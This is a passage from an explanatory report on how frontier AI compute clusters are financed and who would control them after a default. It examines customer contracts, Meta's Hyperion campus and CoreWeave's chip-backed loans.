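# Who ends up controlling frontier compute if data center financing unravels

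## What control of a computing cluster consists of, and who pays for it

Frontier compute is the large clusters of AI chips on which companies train and run the most capable AI models. One cluster can fill a campus of data centers, draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city and cost several billion dollars. The companies that use these clusters often do not pay for them outright. Lenders put up much of the money and take the chips, buildings and long customer contracts as security.

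In 2026, the bonds of CoreWeave, a company that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out, fell in price, which made the risk of default less theoretical. If the borrower behind a large cluster defaults, the chips will still work, and somebody will have to decide what runs on them. Few companies have enough compute to train a frontier model, so who makes that decision matters for competition and safety oversight as well as for the lenders.

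Control of a computing cluster can be divided into five rights: ownership, the lender's lien, physical operation, the customer's contracted use, and the supply of power, chips and software. Different parties can hold these rights at the same time, which makes it hard to determine who would end up in control if financing unravels.

### The five rights

Ownership is legal title to the land, the building or the chips, and it often doesn't decide who controls the cluster. In New Mexico, Doña Ana County owns the site of Project Jupiter, a very large campus whose development STACK Infrastructure leads, but no one would expect the county to choose which models train there. The county leases the site back to the project, an arrangement S&P Global (2026) describes as part of a bond financing. A deed of trust (the document that gives a lender its claim on land) from November 2025 secures a $4.5 billion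 credit line with seven parcels in the county.

A lien is a lender's legal claim on particular assets if the borrower does not pay. It gives the lender little say while payments arrive, but once they stop, the lender can try to take the assets and sell them, within whatever limits a bankruptcy court sets. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp compares a loan against GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) with a mortgage. He says the comparison fails because most houses hold their value for decades, while faster GPUs displace older ones every two or three years and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth.

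A cluster's physical operator is whoever staffs the site, keeps the cooling running and holds the administrator passwords. The operator can cut a customer off in minutes, lawfully or not, and the customer's remedy is a lawsuit. Sometimes one company does all of this. At other sites, a landlord runs the power and cooling while a tenant runs the servers, and each can stop the other's work.

The right of contracted use normally determines who controls a cluster. The customer has paid for a set amount of capacity over a set period, and within those limits it chooses which models to train and whom to serve. But this right depends on the provider's ability to perform the contract.

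Suppliers of power, chips and software cannot choose what a cluster runs, but they can stop it from running or let it become outdated. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years to secure, which makes a site with a live connection hard to replace. A lender that seizes a building without its power contract cannot operate it as a data center until it arranges new power. New chips come from a narrow production chain that relies heavily on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan.

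### The parties and the chain of payments

AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the models and need the compute. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies, which include Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. They own many clusters, lease others, and rent capacity to labs. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Developers construct the data center, secure its grid connection and lease it to a hyperscaler or neocloud. Much of the borrowing happens through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns one project, owes its debt, and is meant to be protected if its sponsor goes bankrupt.

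Private credit funds have become central lenders. They negotiate loans directly with borrowers and hold them until they mature (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, *Financing the AI boom*, 2026). Their money comes from pension plans, endowments and insurers. Banks lend too, usually in safer positions. In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve put the AI exposure of the largest US bank holding companies at close to $1 trillion, a total that covers big technology firms, developers, SPVs, private credit vehicles and utilities (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure*, 2026).

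In a simple case, money passes along the chain like this:

AI lab → hyperscaler → neocloud's SPV → private credit fund → pension plans and insurers

The neocloud also pays rent to a developer, which has its own lenders. Chip makers sell the hardware and, increasingly, guarantee the loans used to buy it.

In June 2026 the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone created a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) to raise $35 billion of debt for Anthropic's computing capacity. The SPV used the money to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, whose rent services the debt. The SPV, which Apollo's financing arm owns, holds title to the chips, while Anthropic has the right to use them. If the rent stops and the chips sell for less than the debt, Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover the shortfall. According to Chicago Booth, the senior notes are therefore a claim on Broadcom's promise, while the junior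 notes are a claim on the chips.

### An illustrative campus

Van Nieuwerburgh, a real estate economist at Columbia Business School, gives round-number costs for an example 200-megawatt campus built for AI training.

| Part | Cost | Basis | Owner in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $2.2 billion | 200 MW at about $11 million per MW | Developer's SPV |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | Substations, transmission upgrades, grid connection | Developer's SPV |
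| IT equipment | $5.6 billion | 70 percent of capacity at about $40 million per MW | Neocloud's SPV |
| Total | $8.2 billion | | |

The costs are his, but the owners are examples. A rack of 72 recent GPUs draws roughly 100 kilowatts, so 70 percent of this campus comes to about 1,400 racks and 100,000 chips. The total is on the low side if the whole site ends up full of GPUs, because the other 60 megawatts would add $2.4 billion at the same price. Equipment would then be about three quarters of the cost, the rule of thumb Aldasoro and colleagues use.

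Suppose an AI lab rents the capacity from a hyperscaler, which has a long contract with the neocloud. The neocloud runs the servers, and the developer runs the power and cooling. A private credit fund has a lien on the chips, and a group of banks has one on the building. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt on buildings and power infrastructure is often 70 to 80 percent of their value, so the banks might have lent between $1.8 billion and $2.1 billion against the developer's $2.6 billion share.

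No party here holds all five rights. The lab decides what the chips do, but it has the weakest contractual position because its contract is with the hyperscaler and it has no direct claim on the neocloud that owns the machines. Some labs sign directly with the neocloud instead, which gives them a claim on the owner but also exposes them more directly to the neocloud's creditors.

### How much of the money comes from outside

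The most widely used estimate of the outside money comes from a July 2025 Morgan Stanley report, *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* (Patkar, Tyler and colleagues, 2025). It forecast that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centers from 2025 through 2028, excluding power. Hyperscalers' cash flow would cover $1.4 trillion. The other $1.5 trillion would include $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds, $150 billion from securitizations (bonds backed by claims on rents or loans), and $350 billion from private equity, venture capital and sovereign investors. The estimates involve, in the report's words, "admittedly some guesswork".

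Hyperscalers are now expected to spend more in two years than the roughly $1.6 trillion forecast for the four years. The Star's *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Morgan Stanley expected four of them to spend $700 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. According to Hepp's figures, hyperscalers issued about $120 billion in bonds in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. That already roughly uses up the extra $200 billion forecast through 2028.

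The Federal Reserve's measure of debt for advanced computing, which excludes one class of private placement, had passed $680 billion for 2026 by October, up from $130 billion in all of 2023, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Borrowing for advanced computing now makes up about 31 percent of investment-grade bond issuance by non-financial companies, up from under 6 percent in 2023, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report.

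Companies have also made commitments that accountants do not yet count as debt. In August 2026, Morgan Stanley's analysts found $1.1 trillion of hyperscaler data center leases that had not begun, plus $1.7 trillion of commitments by seven companies to buy chips, memory and other equipment. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares these with about $770 billion of debt and leases already on the balance sheets. The Fed's November count of these commitments was $3 trillion, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026).

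Adding these totals together would count much of the same money twice, because developers borrow against the leases that hyperscalers sign. The commitments are also mostly undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2040 counts as much as one due next year. Companies could renegotiate some of them.

For control, the type of debt matters more than the total. Hepp counts about $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds, $250 billion of project and data center loans, $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, about $35 billion that specialist compute providers have borrowed against GPUs and other assets, and private credit that he estimates at $200 billion. The hyperscaler bonds, close to half the total, are unsecured, so their holders have a claim on a company such as Amazon or Alphabet but no lien on any cluster. Aldasoro and colleagues find collateral behind only 46 percent of private credit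 loans to AI-related companies, although their sample includes data and cloud businesses of all kinds. The debt that could transfer control of a cluster is a few hundred billion dollars of project, chip and private credit loans.

### Why users, owners and lenders came apart

The big cloud companies used to own and run most of their data centers, so each company held all the rights to those clusters except supply. Many of their clusters still work that way, and an SPV default would not change who controls them.

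Cash is part of the reason for the change. Through 2024, the largest technology companies paid for most of their investment from operating cash flow. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, Amazon took in $42.4 billion from operations and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment (Moltzen 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*).

Hyperscalers can borrow cheaply in their own names, so a shortage of cash cannot fully explain why they lease data centers or finance them through separate vehicles. In mid-2025, Patkar and colleagues estimated that investment-grade bonds cost around 5 percent, while a developer would charge a yield in the high single digits or above on a leased data center. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that companies pay this premium to protect their share prices, because investors value Meta like a software company and a large, visible stock of buildings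 and debt would threaten that valuation. Separate vehicles, like the one behind Meta's Hyperion campus, keep the buildings and debt out of investors' view. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, calls the result "shadow borrowing". Leases also make it easier for a tenant to leave if chips or demand change.

OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, and he judged that they could not support financing on this scale alone. They rented capacity from hyperscalers and, in effect, relied on the hyperscalers' credit. The Anthropic deal in June reduces that dependence less than it seems to, because the lab now relies on a chip maker's credit instead of a cloud company's.

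Insurers and pension funds joined these deals because they want long, steady income. Private credit funds can write terms that deal with construction delays or a late grid connection, which ordinary bonds handle badly. But the deals are opaque. In a November 2026 speech, the Fed's Michael Barr warned that complex financing could make it harder for investors to identify who bears the losses (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026).

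Control does not spread as widely as losses do. A pension plan with a stake in a fund that holds a note on an SPV's chips will never choose a workload, but someone acting on its behalf might. Finding that person means reading the documents in order, starting with the customer contract, which determines who may use the chips and whether the rent behind the debt keeps coming. Next come the debt itself, the clauses that carry one default to other projects, and the signs of how close a default is. Together, these help establish who takes over if the owner fails, and how the answer differs if the customer or the lab is the one that cannot pay. Governments can then block or redirect the result. The last step is to identify the likely buyers, how concentrated compute would become, and which safety duties would still bind whoever holds it.

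## Read the customer contract: take-or-pay, renewal and exit terms

The customer contract comes first because it settles who may use the compute and whether the lenders get paid, and because a well-drafted contract can let the customer keep its capacity under the next owner if the current owner fails.

Lenders also start with the customer contract. The law firm Clifford Chance argues in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that a data center bond's rating is in substance a rating of the lease, because the tenant's rent is the main input to the rating agencies' models. The tenant's credit and any parent guarantee cap the rating, and the other terms determine how close the bond gets to that cap. The firm sells advice on these leases, so it has an interest in the claim, but it offers some evidence. The same sponsor brought two projects to market about six weeks apart. Investors accepted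 a yield roughly 0.2 percentage points lower on the one where a hyperscaler was the tenant than on the one where a hyperscaler only guaranteed an unrated tenant. The firm concedes that timing and construction terms also differed.

### Property leases, equipment leases and cloud contracts

Under a property lease, the customer gets a building or part of one, with power and cooling, and usually installs its own chips. An equipment lease covers the chips but not a place to run them. Under a cloud service contract, the provider keeps the building, the chips and the administrator passwords, and promises to deliver computing capacity.

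*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, shows that Anthropic leases space at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky, leases chips from the $35 billion vehicle that Apollo and Blackstone arranged, and buys cloud capacity from SpaceX.

| | Property lease | Equipment lease | Cloud service contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer receives | Space, power, cooling | Chips | Computing capacity |
| Who usually runs the servers | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor | Provider |
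| Anthropic's example | TeraWulf, about 401 MW | Apollo and Blackstone vehicle | SpaceX |
| Length | 20 years | 5 years | To May 2029, with 90 days' notice |

The cloud customer has the weakest claim to the machines because it has only the provider's promise to perform. Bankruptcy can also affect the three kinds of contract differently.

In the illustrative 200-megawatt campus, the lab and the hyperscaler hold cloud contracts, and the neocloud holds a property lease. The hyperscaler's contract with the neocloud deserves the closest reading because its payments cover the chip loan and fund the rent that the developer's banks rely on.

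### The clauses that decide control

A take-or-pay clause obliges the customer to pay for the agreed capacity even if it doesn't use it. Without one, the customer can cut its bill by running fewer jobs. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the filing describes take-or-pay compute payments in some of Anthropic's 20-year power and data center arrangements, plus uncapped fuel costs that pass through to Anthropic.

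Service credits can reduce even a firm minimum payment. Many contracts allow these deductions from the bill when the site misses targets for things like uptime or cooling. Clifford Chance recommends capping the credits by month and by category, or putting service levels in a separate operating agreement so that the credits don't reduce the rent. Lenders prefer an absolute triple-net lease, under which the tenant also pays taxes, insurance and maintenance and the landlord receives a fixed sum.

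The initial term matters more than the renewals, because rating agencies give little or no value to an extension that the tenant can decline. Clifford Chance describes 15 years plus renewal options as a common structure. The rating agency KBRA (2026) reports initial terms of 15 to 20 years across 12 data centers that QTS and Blackstone lease to hyperscalers. Chip leases are much shorter, so a lab can still hold a powered hall years after its right to the first set of chips has ended. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, reports that one CoreWeave loan runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, which leaves the lender relying largely on renewals or new customers at the end.

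A right to terminate for convenience, or without giving a reason, can make a contract's stated term almost meaningless. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $44 billion from July 2026, when the full fee begins. But either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any time is only about $3.75 billion. SpaceX trains its own Grok models on one of the same clusters, and it could take the compute back from Anthropic within three months, despite the 2029 end date.

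In leases that support bonds, Clifford Chance would allow termination only for a landlord's serious, uncured default or for prolonged events outside anyone's control. Even then, it would limit termination to one phase of the campus and require a fee sized to the outstanding debt.

Consent clauses govern who can replace either party. If the customer can transfer its lease to a weaker company, the lender loses the tenant credit it lent against, so the landlord normally wants a veto tied to a rating or net worth test. If the owner defaults, the lender needs to transfer the site and the lease together. Clifford Chance suggests that the parties agree in advance on "qualified transferees", who can take over without new negotiations. That definition is worth finding because it narrows the list of possible future owners years before any default. A tenant might insist that it exclude the tenant's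 competitors.

Sublease rights let one company hand the use of a cluster to another without a default. Hudson Labs' *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet* includes a 2024 case from company filings in which the server maker Super Micro signed for data center space, passed its rights to another company at the same time, and still owed the supplier more than $292 million. The user and the party responsible for payment can also differ from the start. Fluidstack, a data center developer and operator, has a 25-year sublease at TeraWulf's 168-megawatt Abernathy campus, and Google's credit supports the payments. Fluidstack also has options to shorten the term, so not all 25 years are firm.

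The last clauses cover what happens when a lender forecloses. Lenders usually ask for a subordination, non-disturbance and attornment agreement, in which the tenant accepts that its lease ranks behind the lender's lien, the lender promises not to evict a tenant that keeps paying, and the tenant agrees to treat whoever takes the building as its new landlord. Lenders also want the right to step in before the tenant can cancel, so they can fix the landlord's breach and run the site, normally through a hired operator. On the terms Clifford Chance recommends, the new owner does not inherit the old landlord's liabilities, and the tenant can't leave because of the landlord's insolvency once the lender has stepped in.

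With these agreements in place, a foreclosure on the building changes who collects the rent, but the tenant still chooses the workloads. A cloud customer has no lease to preserve, so it needs a separate promise from the provider's chip lender and a competent operator to keep the servers running.

### Hyperion

The terms for Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, are unusually well documented. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* gives Hyperion's size as 2.064 gigawatts, about ten times that of the illustrative campus.

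Funds managed by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, own 80 percent of the venture behind the campus, and Meta kept 20 percent (Meta, 2025). The venture pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure, but not for chips. Moody's notes that hyperscalers generally buy the computing equipment themselves once they take control of a leased building (*Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, 2026).

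An SPV called Beignet Investor borrowed $27.3 billion for the project in October 2025, at a yield of 6.58 percent and with a final maturity in 2049. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the debt at roughly $27 billion against $30 billion of assets, or 90 percent leverage. He estimates that Meta could have borrowed in its own name for at least a percentage point less, saving more than $5 billion over the life of the bond. He reports that Blue Owl paid about $2.5 billion for its stake, but Meta put Blue Owl's cash contribution at about $7 billion. The larger figure may include borrowed money, because Meta also said that debt would fund part of what Blue Owl raised.

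It also matters which entity owes the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh treats Beignet as the venture itself. Milbank (2025), the law firm that advised the bank selling the bonds, describes Blue Owl's funds raising the money to invest in the venture, and Meta's statement is consistent with this. If Milbank's description is right, bondholders who enforced their claims might first acquire Blue Owl's 80 percent interest in the venture instead of title to the buildings, and Meta would still be their partner. The collateral documents would settle this, but only qualified institutional buyers can see the offering memorandum, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026).

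Meta's leases begin in 2029 with an initial term of four years and options that can extend them to 20. Rent for the first four years totals $12.31 billion, less than half the debt, and Meta can then leave. Because this gives the lenders far less certainty than a 15-year lease would, Meta added a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset is worth less than an agreed floor.

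Meta's guarantee sets a floor on the campus's value that starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. Meta has to pay only if it ends or declines to renew a lease and the property is then worth less than its floor. Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the floor for the whole campus has fallen to $25 billion and the remaining debt is $23 billion, and the campus sells for $15 billion. Meta would owe the $10 billion difference between the floor and the sale price, and the combined $25 billion would be enough to repay the bonds. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, up to the last renewal decision in 2045. If Meta renews then, it owes rent until the bonds mature in 2049, so the end of the guarantee leaves no gap.

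Meta stays in control if it renews each time. It uses the campus, manages the property and decides which chips go in, while Blue Owl's funds hold a majority stake but have little say over the workloads. Lenders have a thin margin. Schmedders, citing Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, puts the cash available at $1.12 for every $1 of debt payments, so a fall of about 11 percent in that cash would use up the margin. According to MTS, bonds on power plants that sell into the open market usually require $1.40 to $1.50. Lenders accepted less here because they were relying on Meta.

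If Meta leaves and honors its guarantee, the site goes up for sale and Meta covers any shortfall between the sale price and the guaranteed floor. The buyer gets buildings with a rare two-gigawatt power supply, but Meta would probably keep the compute, because it could move its chips to another campus. Each property has its own lease and guarantee, so Meta can also leave only some of them, and Hyperion could end up split between Meta and another company. MTS relays a report from Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan that the floor stays above the outstanding debt at every date. If that is wrong at any date, or if the undisclosed conditions on the payment are not met, the bondholders would bear the loss.

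If Meta leaves and cannot pay, the venture would have a claim on a failing company and a campus without a tenant. The bondholders would have the strongest position, and they would probably need to hire an operator or find a buyer. The bondholders can change because the debt can be sold. Funds run by Pimco, the bond manager, put about $18 billion into it, but Schmedders reports that they had cut the position by about half by late October 2026.

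This outcome looks remote, since Moody's rated Meta Aa3, its fourth-highest grade, in February 2026. But Meta would be most likely to abandon Hyperion in a slump in AI demand, when few others would want the site. The sale price would then be low and the guarantee payment large, just as Meta's own finances were weakening.

Accountants have struggled with the question of control too. Meta decided that it did not have to consolidate the venture, meaning to report its assets and debts as Meta's own. According to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this but listed the judgment as a critical audit matter, a label for especially difficult parts of an audit. Meta has since reused the structure for a campus in El Paso, where it formed an 80/20 venture with BlackRock. The terms in Meta's announcement include $12.5 billion of debt, four-year leases with four extensions, and residual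 value guarantees.

### Why the commitment totals differ

For Hyperion, only the $12.31 billion of initial rent counts as a lease commitment, although the debt is more than twice that. Under US accounting rules, a company includes a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70 percent. The company records a payout under a residual value guarantee only when the payout is probable. Meta can reasonably argue that neither condition is met, even though, as Van Nieuwerburgh points out, it will eventually have to either renew or face the guarantee.

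Published counts also cover different dates, companies and kinds of promise.

| Source | As of | Companies | Included | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | End of 2025 | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle | All future lease payments | $969 billion |
| Moody's | End of 2025 | Same five | Only leases that had not started | $662 billion |
| Sean | November 2026 | Same five | Only leases that had not started | About $1.3 trillion |
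| 9fin | Latest 2026 results | Same five, Nvidia, SpaceX | Unstarted leases, purchase and supply commitments | $2.7 trillion |
| KBRA | August 2026 | Same five, Nvidia, Broadcom | Leases, purchases, cloud capacity, guarantees | $3.2 trillion |

The two Moody's figures, often rounded to $970 billion and $660 billion, differ by the $307 billion of leases that had already started and were therefore on balance sheets. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) calculates $1.3 trillion, and the gap between that and Moody's $662 billion comes almost entirely from the difference in dates. Meta alone went from $182.88 billion of unstarted leases at the end of March 2026 to $278.99 billion at the end of June, and signed about $68 billion more in July, btw.media reports. The news service 9fin reaches $2.7 trillion by adding orders for equipment and supplies, which are little help in determining who will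 occupy a building. KBRA's $3.2 trillion includes the maximum payable under guarantees that may never require payment. KBRA advises analysts to look at fixed obligations, capacity commitments and contingent support separately.

Rating agencies also treat the same lease differently. For Hyperion, MTS reports that S&P adds eight years of assumed rent to Meta's debt but leaves out the guarantee. Moody's has said it may adjust for a likely renewal, a likely guarantee payment, or both. IFR (2026) describes this stance as at odds with S&P's.

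None of these totals separates contracts that bind the customer from contracts it can leave. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX could end in three months, but they can look similar to a 15-year triple-net lease in a headline about signed capacity.

### Late delivery and the limits of take-or-pay

Most of the leases in these totals have not started because the landlord has not yet handed over a working building. As Sean explains, a lease commences when the building, cooling and power are ready for the tenant, not when it is signed. Microsoft expects some of its leases to start as late as fiscal 2034, and Meta expects some to start in 2036. Over that long a period, grid connections or transformer orders could be delayed.

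A take-or-pay clause does not always lock in the customer, because it normally applies only to capacity that the provider has made available. If the contract also sets a final delivery date and the provider misses it, the customer may be able to end the contract before its first payment falls due. So the minimum payment has to be read together with the date payments start and the remedy for late delivery.

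Some contracts rule out this exit. RD Michigan Property Owner I, which owns a Michigan project and sold $14 billion of notes, has a lease under which rent begins on a fixed date and the tenant cannot terminate for late delivery. KBRA counts both terms as strengths because it expects the buildings to be completed in stages between December 2026 and January 2028. At Hyperion, Meta must also pay full rent if construction runs late, and it recovers the money gradually through credits, according to findvalue23's *Study*, which interprets S&P's report. Clifford Chance similarly recommends that the tenant pay in full and receive its rent credit only from what remains after the lenders are paid.

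Other deals leave the hyperscaler at least partly free to exit. Clifford Chance describes high-yield bonds for which the hyperscaler's support is capped, absent, or starts only when rent does. Until rent begins, bondholders carry the construction risk, even if the announcement names a famous company.

Suppose the grid connection at the illustrative campus arrives nine months late. If the hyperscaler's payments start on a fixed date, it pays for capacity that does not exist yet, the neocloud keeps making its chip loan payments, and no party is replaced. If the contract instead lets the hyperscaler cancel after six months, the neocloud could be left with $5.6 billion of equipment, a lease on a building without power and no customer. The lab would still have its contract with the hyperscaler, which would have to find the capacity somewhere else. The hyperscaler might instead use the threat of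 cancelling to get a lower price, and it would then keep the compute while the chip lender's security lost value.

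## Read the debt: chip loans, securitizations and guarantees

When the hyperscaler on the illustrative campus cancels its contract, a private credit fund still has a lien on the chips and a group of banks has a lien on the building. If the neocloud has sold bonds in its own name, those bondholders also have a claim. Only some of these creditors could end up running the cluster they helped pay for.

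| Claim | Who owes the debt | What the lender can take | What the lender still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan on chips | The SPV that owns the chips | Chips, customer contract, cash accounts, the SPV's shares | The building and its power, unless the SPV's leases come too |
| Loan or bond on a building | The developer's SPV | Land, building, power equipment, rent | The tenant's chips |
| Unsecured bond | The neocloud's parent company | No particular asset, only a share of what the parent has left | Any direct route to the cluster |

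### What a chip lender can take

CoreWeave borrows to buy chips through delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), which it draws in stages as equipment arrives. A separate subsidiary borrows for each deal. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for DDTL 5.0, a $3.1 billion loan signed in May, lists what the lenders can claim.

The lenders have a first claim on nearly everything the borrower and its subsidiaries own, including the customer contracts and any data center leases that CoreWeave has transferred to the borrower. They also have a claim on the borrower's shares. If paper share certificates exist, the lenders' agent holds them along with signed, undated transfer forms.

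The shares are probably the most useful part of the collateral package. The borrower rents space at four sites, so a lender that took only the chips would own servers in other companies' buildings. By taking the shares, the lender gets the whole subsidiary, including the customer contract and the right to occupy the space, and can keep the machines running while it looks for a buyer. The agreement also reduces the risk of ending up with servers without power, because the lenders fund equipment only after its data hall has power and the site has contracted enough power for the full customer term.

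Lenders can get control of the cash well before they take any machines. The subsidiary keeps its money at banks that have agreed to follow instructions from the lenders' agent once the agent gives notice. Even without a default, CoreWeave can take money out only if the subsidiary has made its scheduled payments and its reserve account is full. A serious breach that would let either side cancel one of two named customer contracts triggers a cash trap, which holds surplus cash in a locked account.

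A single lender usually can't seize the collateral on its own. The agreement leaves the main decisions to the "required lenders", which in most loans of this kind means the holders of more than half the debt. Because loans can be sold, a rival could gain control of a cluster cheaply by buying enough of the debt to control this vote. DDTL 5.0 therefore bars competitors named by CoreWeave from buying into the loan. It exempts a competitor's genuine debt fund, and a lender that CoreWeave names after it has bought in can keep its share.

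### CoreWeave's seven loans

*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares all seven loan agreements clause by clause. The loan balances totaled about $17.6 billion at the end of September 2026.

| Loan | Balance, September 30, 2026 | Final maturity | How the agreement sets repayments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | $1.14 billion | March 2028 | Quarterly |
| DDTL 2.0 | $2.80 billion | August 2030 | Quarterly, 1.40-times contract test |
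| DDTL 2.1 | $2.49 billion | March 2031 | Quarterly, 1.40-times contract test with a minimum schedule |
| DDTL 3.0 | $2.32 billion | August 2030 | Monthly percentages |
| DDTL 4.0 | $4.58 billion | March 2032 | Monthly percentages |
| DDTL 5.0 | $2.75 billion | November 2031 | Monthly percentages |
| DDTL 5.5 | $1.56 billion | About August 2031 | Monthly percentages |

Each loan has its own waterfall, the contractual order in which a deal's cash pays costs, lenders and owners. The customer's money goes into the deal's account and pays its loan before CoreWeave receives anything. CoreWeave guarantees most of these loans, but lenders rely first on the deal's own cash.

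The loans finance between 60 and 90 percent of the equipment's cost, and the percentage is a good indication of what the lender is relying on. DDTL 4.0 is at the top of the range. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion support it. The loan received investment-grade ratings of A3 and A (low), according to CoreWeave, even though its lenders have almost no recourse to the parent. The subsidiary must keep about three months of debt payments and running costs in reserve, according to CoreWeave's first-quarter report (2026). Some loans under DDTL 2.0 are at the bottom of the range. They lack an investment-grade rating, finance only 60 percent of the equipment and carry interest of 13 percentage points over SOFR, the benchmark overnight rate for dollar loans, compared with 2.25 points over SOFR for DDTL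 4.0's floating-rate portion.

Under DDTL 2.0 and 2.1, the subsidiary has to repay enough each quarter both to keep projected cash from customer contracts at least 1.40 times the remaining debt payments and to keep the loan below a set share of the chips' depreciated cost.

Suppose the neocloud on the illustrative campus borrows 80 percent of its $5.6 billion equipment bill, or $4.48 billion, and repays it evenly over five years. At 9 percent interest, roughly the rate on DDTL 2.1 and 3.0, the payments total about $5.7 billion, so a test requiring contract cash of 1.40 times payments would require about $8 billion. If the hyperscaler then negotiated the contract down to $7 billion, it could support only $5 billion of payments, and the neocloud would have to repay several hundred million dollars early.

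When contracts end before the loan matures, this test shifts repayments toward the loan's early years. CoreWeave repaid $1.85 billion of DDTL 2.0 in the first half of 2026, more than a third of the balance at the start of the year.

DDTL 2.1 is stricter. If CoreWeave and a customer shorten or reprice a covered contract, the loan's repayments can't fall below the schedule set in September 2025 unless the lenders agree. CoreWeave would have to make up the difference from other sources, so a price cut that kept a customer could still leave the subsidiary short of cash.

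DDTL 5.0 and 5.5 also have a test based on recent results. CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) sets the minimum ratio of operating income to debt payments over the past three months at 1.35 for DDTL 5.0. Any ratio below 1.35 is a breach, although income could fall by about a quarter from that minimum and still cover the payments. Lenders can therefore start making demands while the subsidiary is still paying them in full. CoreWeave can remedy some breaches by putting in new equity. An amendment to another of its loans, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, counts new equity alongside customer payments when comparing cash received with the cash the contract was supposed to produce.

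CoreWeave's DDTL 5.5 loan runs for roughly five years, but the customer contracts behind it average three. CoreWeave (2026) presents this gap as a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips. The lenders accepted the renewal risk but charged 5.50 percentage points over SOFR, up from 4.50 on DDTL 5.0 three months earlier. DDTL 4.0 was much cheaper but had stronger contractual backing, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). If the original customers leave after three years, CoreWeave can rent the chips to others, within criteria set by the loan agreement. The lenders therefore have some say over who the next customers are, even if CoreWeave never defaults.

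CoreWeave's public filings omit the repayment percentages and the spreadsheet that sets how quickly the DDTL 5.0 chips depreciate under the loan. Outsiders can see each balance but can't work out exactly when the chips might be worth less than the debt.

### What is left for unsecured lenders

CoreWeave had about $6.3 billion of unsecured senior and convertible notes at the end of 2025 and added $14.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That brings the total to about $21 billion, more than the seven deal loans combined.

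After a default, the noteholders can demand early repayment and sue the parent, but they have no lien on any cluster. The parent's main asset is its ownership of the subsidiaries, and each subsidiary must repay its own lenders first. If a subsidiary has chips and contracts worth $3 billion and owes $2.5 billion on its loan, only $500 million is left for the parent's creditors.

Some of CoreWeave's equipment is outside the deal subsidiaries. CoreWeave's 2025 annual report (CoreWeave, 2026) describes one- to three-year loans from equipment manufacturers that give the manufacturer a claim on the financed equipment. Cape Fear Advisors puts vendor financing with recourse to the parent at $6.9 billion at the end of September. Two racks in the same hall could therefore belong to different CoreWeave companies and secure different debts, so tracing control requires the lien filings and equipment lists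 as well as the company's total debt.

Lenders now accept a much lower rate on CoreWeave debt backed by a Meta contract and a lien than on debt backed only by CoreWeave's promise to pay. *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that banks were preparing a $4.5 billion loan, at an expected 7 to 7.5 percent, to buy chips for Meta's use in Dalton, Georgia. On the same day, CoreWeave's unsecured bond due in 2031 yielded 18 percent. The loan had not launched when Ehsan wrote, so its final price could differ.

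Earlier that month, CoreWeave had ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). It plans to rely on deal loans, customer prepayments, vendor financing and its own cash flow. If it keeps to that plan, lenders with liens will have a claim on more of its new chips.

### Buildings and securitizations

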